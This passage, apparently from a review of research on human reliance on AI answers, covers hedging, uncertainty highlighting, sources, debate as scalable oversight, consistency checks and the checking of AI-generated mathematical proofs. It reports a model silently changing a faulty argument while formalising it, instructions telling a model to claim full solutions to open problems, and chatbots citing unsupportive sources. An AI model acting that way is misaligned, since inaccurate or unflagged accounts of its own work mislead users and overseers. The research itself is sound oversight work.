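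The wording affected why people thought the system was hedging. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the hedges to the system's own limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group, where people more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. People in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system again (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.4). A developer might therefore prefer the impersonal wording even if the first-person wording protected users better.

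### Marking doubtful figures

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tried colouring the doubtful figures. In both experiments, people compared pairs of cars for a delivery business and had to pick the one with more cargo space for its length.

In the first experiment, which measured the problem without trying to solve it, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on GPT-3.5. On four easy comparisons, people using the model were right about as often as those using ordinary search (95% versus 92%) and took about half as long. In the fifth comparison, the model tended to understate a Toyota's cargo space because it gave the figure with the rear seats up. On that comparison, 47% of people using the model were right, compared with 93%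 of those using ordinary search.

On that comparison, people who used the model showed no sign of telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The model gave accurate information to 24 of the 51 and wrong information to the other 27, depending on how they worded their queries. All 24 chose the right car, and all 27 chose the wrong one. Afterwards, people rated the model's results just as reliable as the search engine's.

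In the second experiment, 120 people used a tool based on an older model, GPT-3. One group saw plain text. For a second group, the tool coloured a number red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and green otherwise. A third group saw only the red. On the comparison designed to produce an error, 26% were right with plain text, 58% with both colours and 53% with red alone. On the two easy comparisons, Spatharioti and colleagues describe accuracy as high and comparable in all three groups, but give no percentages. The colours therefore seem to have led people to accept fewer wrong answers and nearly as many right ones. They did not significantly reduce how reliable people thought the tool was.

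The gain came largely from follow-up questions. Among people who began by asking the model for the whole comparison and were shown colours, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up question when the first answer was likely to be wrong, compared with 5 of 24 when it was right. Among those shown plain text, only 2 of 19 did so in each case.

A second query was unusually useful in this study because the researchers had secretly given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last comparison. Asking again therefore usually produced the right answer, and red figures were mostly errors. If a chatbot is wrong about a painkiller, asking again may produce the same mistake, and the mistake would appear in green if the model had assigned it high confidence.

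### Warnings and answers that take more work

Colouring did less well in an experiment where people could not ask again. For Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 400 people answered two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers compared plain advice with three alternatives:

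- A disclaimer at the end of the advice began "Remember to verify this information".
- Red and pink highlighting marked words to which the model had given a low probability.
- An implicit answer argued for an option without naming it, or left out the last step of a calculation, so that people had to work out what the advice was.

The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the logic questions, when it differed from their first answer.

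| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting lowered the rate at which people followed right advice by 14 points and wrong advice by 18, so it mostly made them follow less advice. The implicit answers did somewhat better, lowering the rates by 8 and 19 points. Only the disclaimer raised the rate for right advice while lowering it for wrong advice, and only the disclaimer gave a significantly better ratio of the two rates than plain advice did (p = 0.04). This evidence is modest because it comes from two questions and one of several comparisons.

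None of the three measures clearly helped people tell good advice from bad in the jar task. Advice counted as good if following it would have improved a person's own estimate. People moved more than halfway towards plain advice 80% of the time when it was good and 61% of the time when it was bad. With implicit answers, which left people to finish the sum themselves, both figures were 45%. Bo and colleagues conclude that such measures reduce over-reliance but generally fail to make reliance more appropriate.

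On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they had decided correctly, so it did not help them spot their mistakes. The disclaimer helped a little here too, since people who saw it gained less confidence from following wrong advice than right advice.

It is unclear why a fixed sentence worked better than colours that carry some information, though the sentence took little effort to read and people could act on it by rethinking the question. In Liao and Sundar's experiment on health claims, a warning without a way to check made little or no difference to trust. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every answer, but their participants saw it only four times.

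### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately. Their 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions taken from books of surprising facts, with help from a fictional model called Theta. Half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

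| Answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean that people accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. The researchers had kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

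Explanations raised users' acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 5. The 6-point difference suggests that explanations help users tell the two apart, but its margin of error is about nine points either way, so it may be due to chance. Sources did clearly better. They raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and the 16-point difference between these effects was statistically significant.

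Adding an explanation to the sources made people accept 9 percentage points more of the wrong answers and 6 or 7 points more of the right ones. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the model is right. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and people judged 52.6% of answers correctly with sources alone and 51.5% with both. If Theta had been right 95% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would have judged 71% correctly with sources alone and 77% with both.

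Some explanations contradicted the answer. One of Theta's answers was that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, and none of the 12 for right answers did, so a reader could have rejected every contradictory answer in this set without rejecting a right one. Yet people accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was contradictory, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

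### Sources that users do not open or understand

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. Adding links to a wrong answer that had no explanation still raised people's rating of how well it was justified from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7. One participant found answers with sources "more credible", and 29 said they had gone against an answer because it had none. But the researchers had attached links equally often to right and wrong answers, so the presence of a link was no evidence that an answer was right.

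Opening the links went with better judgement.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No sources offered | 72.7% | 80.5% |
| Sources offered, none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 63.0% |

People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect who clicked or which answers they doubted. There is no sign in the table that unopened links made people accept more wrong answers, although they did make wrong answers look better justified. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant and mostly accurate sources. They suspect that worthless sources could do harm by making an answer look trustworthy, but did not test this. Chatbots do cite pages that don't support their claims, and users who never open those pages cannot tell.

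Even people who opened a source accepted 63% of the wrong answers. To catch an error, a reader has to find the relevant passage, understand it and notice that it conflicts with the answer. Some readers stop before that, like one participant in Kim and colleagues' experiment on hedges, who took a link's title as confirmation if it seemed to agree with the answer.

A reader who can't understand a source may be misled in much the same way. If the patient with the headache opens a pharmacology paper, she can see that it mentions both her blood thinner and the painkiller, but she may not be able to tell whether a table of clotting times means that taking the painkiller for a few days is safe. She knows only that the paper is on the right subject, which would probably be true whether the chatbot's reply was right or wrong. If looking at the paper reassures her, she trusts the reply more without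 having a reason to.

### Questions before the answer

Some chatbots now ask about a user's preferences before they answer, which can improve the answer but may also affect how carefully people read it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a door lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three answers. One met all the stated requirements, and the other two each broke one, for instance by proposing to install a lock in two weeks when the deadline was one week. The requirements stayed on the screen, so anyone could have found the mistakes.

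The questions made people more likely to accept answers without changing them, whether the answers were sound (76%, up from 61%) or flawed (52%, up from 39%). The two increases are nearly equal, and d′, which measures how well people told sound answers from flawed ones, hardly changed (from 0.56 to 0.66). People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reading each response, compared with 81 seconds for the others. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the effect.

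It was partly reasonable for people to accept more of the sound answers, because those answers now fitted their preferences. But they also accepted 60% of the flawed answers unchanged when the mistake was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere, which is harder to justify. Because the assistant had respected their preference on that point, they may have assumed it had also respected the requirement.

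Factual errors might have been even harder to notice. In a pilot study with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a statement that contradicted its linked source. Zheng and colleagues therefore left factual errors out of the main experiment.

### Whether an explanation must let users verify the answer

Results are just as mixed for other kinds of AI advice. In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis count seven with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no clear effect. The positive examples include second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which adds delays or steps that make people think before they accept advice. Those with no clear effect include showing the AI's uncertainty and giving explanations based on examples or on features of the case.

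Most of the examples listed as negative are circumstances, such as a difficult task or a poor first impression of the system, so the five negative results do not mean that five aids backfired. Counting results also gives a small study the same weight as a large one, though a small study can easily miss a real effect.

To account for such mixed results, Fok and Weld proposed that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the answer. In their view, an explanation can be easy to follow and accurately describe how the system reached its conclusion, yet still not help. A route drawn through a maze helps because anyone can trace it to the exit, whereas a patient who reads a clear account of how a painkiller affects clotting couldn't say which step was wrong. They think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation, so they expect explanations to help only rarely.

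Several of the results above fit this theory. Theta's explanations mainly made people more willing to accept its answers. Its sources, which people could use to check those answers, improved their judgement. Coloured figures helped when people could ask again and get the correct measurement, but did little when they couldn't.

Other results show that extra information can help people judge answers they can't verify. Steyvers and colleagues' participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's confidence, though most couldn't check the answers. This result is compatible with Fok and Weld's argument about explanations, because a statement of confidence isn't an explanation. But people who said they couldn't solve Palod and colleagues' exam problems also judged answers somewhat better with reasoning traces or two-sided explanations than with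 the answer alone, although the groups were small.

Contradictions are a more difficult case for the theory. Theta's answer ranked skin above lungs in percentage of water, then listed 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. A reader who knows neither figure can see that these statements can't all be true, which gives her a good reason to doubt the answer even though she hasn't verified it. Calling this partial verification would make the theory cover almost any useful clue.

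These cases fit better with the objection in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation can help merely by correlating with the right answer. Verification is the strongest case because a successful check would rule out a wrong answer. Weaker clues can disappear as models change. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training made the arguments for wrong answers more consistent, so a reader who relied on contradictions would have caught fewer wrong answers. The patient could still check the reply against a line in the hospital leaflet that names both of her medicines and states whether she can take them together.

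## Measuring trust when nobody has the answer key

A leaflet can settle the painkiller question because pharmacologists already know the answer. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published answers to mathematical questions that no expert had settled. An unreleased model had written them, in 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain problems.

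A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

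The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that figure counts only the problems that somebody had found within days, so it isn't an error rate. A random sample would give a better estimate. About 216 of the 372 main results have no Lean proof. If experts checked 30 of these, chosen at random, and found serious errors in 3, the error rate among all 216 would probably be between 2% and 27%. Narrowing that range would take a great deal of experts' time.

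### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from basic axioms, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. If a problem concerns all whole numbers above 2 and the formal version accidentally covers only the even ones, the kernel will accept a proof of the easier claim. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

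A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The argument factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when it should be (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model used the correct factors without mentioning the change and produced a valid proof, so anyone who took the Lean code as a check on the written argument would have accepted a faulty argument.

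Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper requires control of four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code requires five and therefore proves less. They conclude that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's proof, but they take no position on whether the paper is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

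Later checks have varied in scope. By 19 October, human experts had worked through the proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Unlike most of the others, that paper had been edited to make it readable. In November, five physicists confirmed that another OpenAI proof, about the foundations of the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, answered the intended question. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they compared the Lean code with the problem but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

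On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checking programs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's proof-checking kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Agreement between these versions is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between language models, which often share mistakes.

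A mathematician can thus have very good reason to believe a theorem whose proof nobody understands. Someone who can't read the formal statement has to trust the people who can, much as Hardwig's layperson trusts an expert. But few of the questions people ask chatbots can be stated in Lean.

### Looking for contradictions

Two answers that contradict each other can't both be right, and a researcher can see this without knowing which is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this idea to test models. In its tests, a chess program gave opposite verdicts on equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, though a record can't get worse. A model asked to decide on bail granted it to one defendant only after the researchers added a crime to his record.

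When a model gives probabilities, the researcher can also work out the minimum size of the error. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a law will pass this year and a 50% chance that it won't. These add up to 120% instead of 100%, so at least one is wrong by 10 points or more. Someone who relied on both numbers might pay 70 cents for a bet that the law will pass and 50 cents for a bet that it won't, each returning a dollar if it wins. Exactly one bet would win, so they would lose 20 cents whatever happened.

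*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, a later paper by Paleka and colleagues, uses guaranteed profits of this kind to measure inconsistency. Models that contradicted themselves less tended to make forecasts that proved more accurate. The check may therefore help someone choose between models, but passing it doesn't show that a particular answer is right. A model that gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 30% chance of not happening passes even if the real chance of it happening is 5%. So does a model that consistently repeats the same mistake, as Wang and colleagues' model sometimes did.

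Contradictions could also show, without an answer key, that users are overconfident. Suppose a chatbot answers yes or no to the same question depending on how someone words it. A researcher shows the yes to one group and the no to another, and each group is on average 85% sure that its answer is right. At most one answer is right, so the two averages should add up to no more than 100%. They add up to 170%, so people are on average at least 35 points too confident.

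This wouldn't prove that anyone's trust was unjustified. If participants know only that the chatbot is right on 85% of similar questions, their evidence supports 85% confidence, and the researcher has chosen a question on which that evidence misleads them. A fairer test would then show everyone both answers. Anyone who remained 85% sure of the first would need a good reason for preferring it.

### Waiting for the answer

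Sometimes the answer becomes known later, and researchers can then score people's confidence against it, as with the forecasts described earlier. For the mathematics release, mathematicians could estimate how likely each unformalised result was to be right, and researchers could score those estimates as results were proved in Lean or withdrawn.

But the results that get settled may not be typical. Suppose that after a year 100 of the 216 unformalised results have Lean proofs, OpenAI has withdrawn 10, and the other 106 are still open. Then 91% of the settled results are right, but the share among all 216 could be anything from 46%, if every open result is wrong, to 95%, if every one is right. Sound proofs may be easier to formalise, which would make the 91% too high. Experts may also look hardest for errors in the most surprising results, which would make it too low.

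Waiting for the outcome also works badly for judging advice. If a chatbot recommends one treatment over another, the patient finds out only what happened after the one she chose. When an answer would take 30 years to arrive, researchers have to score people on questions with earlier answers and assume that those who do well would also judge the distant questions well.

### Hearing both sides

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who couldn't answer the question alone can still follow the exchange.

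Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. People who saw only the question and the possible answers were right 60% of the time, and those who judged a debate were right 88% of the time. Language models were right 48% of the time without a debate and 76% with one. The judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive, which is encouraging because persuasive models might instead have been better at defending wrong answers.

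Kenton and colleagues (2024) used only models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, but tested a wider range of tasks. Judges were right more often after a debate than after hearing a single adviser argue for a randomly assigned answer, which is a weak baseline. Debate also did better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On other tasks, such as mathematics and science questions, the results of that comparison were mixed.

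Results with people as judges are mixed too. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 about 10% more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser. The gain was larger for people whose views already matched the scientific consensus than for sceptics. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022) found that reading written arguments for two opposing answers did not improve people's accuracy, but that reading passages other people had selected from the text did.

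Much of the benefit in Khan and colleagues' experiment may therefore have come from the quotations, because each genuine quotation gave the judge a piece of the hidden story. When nobody knows the answer, there may be no text that settles the question for a debater to quote, and both debaters may share a mistaken assumption that neither challenges.

### From questions with an answer key to questions without one

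Researchers can test these methods only on questions that somebody can settle, and then have to assume that the methods work about as well on other questions. Experiments that hide a text from the judge, or have non-experts work with a model, depend on the same assumption. It matters most for questions that experts can't settle, but it is also weakest there, because those questions are likely to differ from the ones used in the tests.

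Kenton and colleagues found a clear benefit with hidden texts but not a reliable one elsewhere, which counts against assuming that the benefit carries over to other settings. Hossain and colleagues found that models' own accuracy also varies with the questions.

OpenAI's mathematics release is an extreme case. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had done so well on OpenAI's existing mathematics tests that they could no longer measure its progress. OpenAI then gave it about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or 9%. Leech and colleagues note that this is well below the 45% in an earlier announcement, so even among unsolved problems the success rate depends heavily on which ones the model is given.

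A model can fail to solve a problem without giving a wrong answer, so a reader deciding how far to trust its claimed proofs would need to know how many of its claims on the other 3,600 or so problems were false. OpenAI has not published that number, and Sutherland argues that it should list the problems the model failed to solve. The instructions also encouraged false claims, since according to thezvi they told the model to present a full solution even if a problem was open. A model that follows such an instruction is unlikely to admit that it failed, so a confident manuscript is weak evidence that its proof is sound.

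Researchers can partly test whether a method that works on settled questions will also work on unsettled ones. They choose the method using questions settled before a certain date, then score it on questions settled afterwards. If it works equally well on both, it is more likely to work on the next questions to be settled. But this test leaves out the questions that stay unsettled, which may be the hardest.

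### Personal questions

Some questions have no answer key because they may have no single right answer. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how often people ask language models to settle such questions. They counted a message as "oracle" use if the user asked for an interpretation, a verdict, a decision or a finished text.

| Subject of the message | Oracle use | Other use |
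|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Asking for several ways to read the text |
| Judging right and wrong | Asking whether a manager was unfair | Asking what might make the criticism fair or unfair |
| Choosing what to do | Asking for a decision or a plan | Asking for options |
| Writing to someone | Asking for a complete message | Asking for edits to one's own draft |

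A language model classified the messages, and on a test set of 219 it agreed with two human experts about as well as they agreed with each other. The measure records what people ask for, but not what they do with the reply. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may feel disappointed by the answer and realise from that what she wanted all along. The measure also counts a request to write "I can't make it tonight", which may save typing without handing over any judgement.

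In an experiment, 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about, either with an AI system or with what they believed was another participant. Oracle messages made up 20.0% of those sent to the AI and 11.1% of those sent to the supposed person. Most of the difference came from requests for the other party to make the decision. The supposed person was a language model playing a human. It may have written differently from the AI system, so some of the gap could be a response to its replies rather than to its label as a person.

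Cheng and colleagues also analysed 95,405 messages from 1,015 people who used one of three chatbots over three weeks. Oracle messages made up 5.4% of messages to a chatbot that affirmed users' views, 5.5% to one that challenged them and 4.4% to a balanced one. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the chatbots' behaviour probably caused the difference, but the difference is only about one message in a hundred.

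A separate group of 52 people ranked how they thought they used AI, then donated their chat histories, about 141,000 messages in all. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent use. Asking the model to decide came fourth in their rankings but first in their messages. When an oracle use was among someone's three most frequent uses, they had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 48% of the time, compared with 17% for other uses. Poor memory alone wouldn't explain why the mistakes ran mostly in one direction, though people may also have preferred to report the more thoughtful uses. After seeing the results, 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said the amount was about right. These were regular users who were willing to share their chats, so other people may be better or worse at judging their own use.

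Asking users which answers they like won't show which ones deserve trust. In another test, 200 people generally preferred replies that settled the question, but they chose the less directive ones when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation.

Many personal questions contain parts with right answers. Suppose the patient asks whether to keep taking her blood thinner, which lowers her risk of a stroke this year from 3% to 2% but raises her risk of a serious bleed from 1% to 3%. A cardiologist could check those figures, so the patient's trust in them can be deserved or misplaced in the usual sense. Whether she should continue also depends on how bad each outcome would be for her. On these figures, continuing makes sense only if she considers a stroke more than twice as bad as a bleed, so a chatbot's answer that simply tells her to continue depends on that assumption.

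We can't assign a probability to the chatbot being right about that comparison, so deserved trust has to mean something else here. It could mean that she would still endorse the advice after learning the facts and thinking it over. A researcher could ask her again a month later, but she would know only how her own choice had turned out, and the chatbot might have influenced her values in the meantime. A contradiction test avoids some of these problems. The researcher gives the chatbot the same facts twice, saying once that the patient would like to stop and once that she would like to continue. If it agrees with her both times, its agreement gives her no reason to be surer of either choice. She could still trust its percentages as far as its record supports, and ask it how the choice would change if she minded a stroke more or less.
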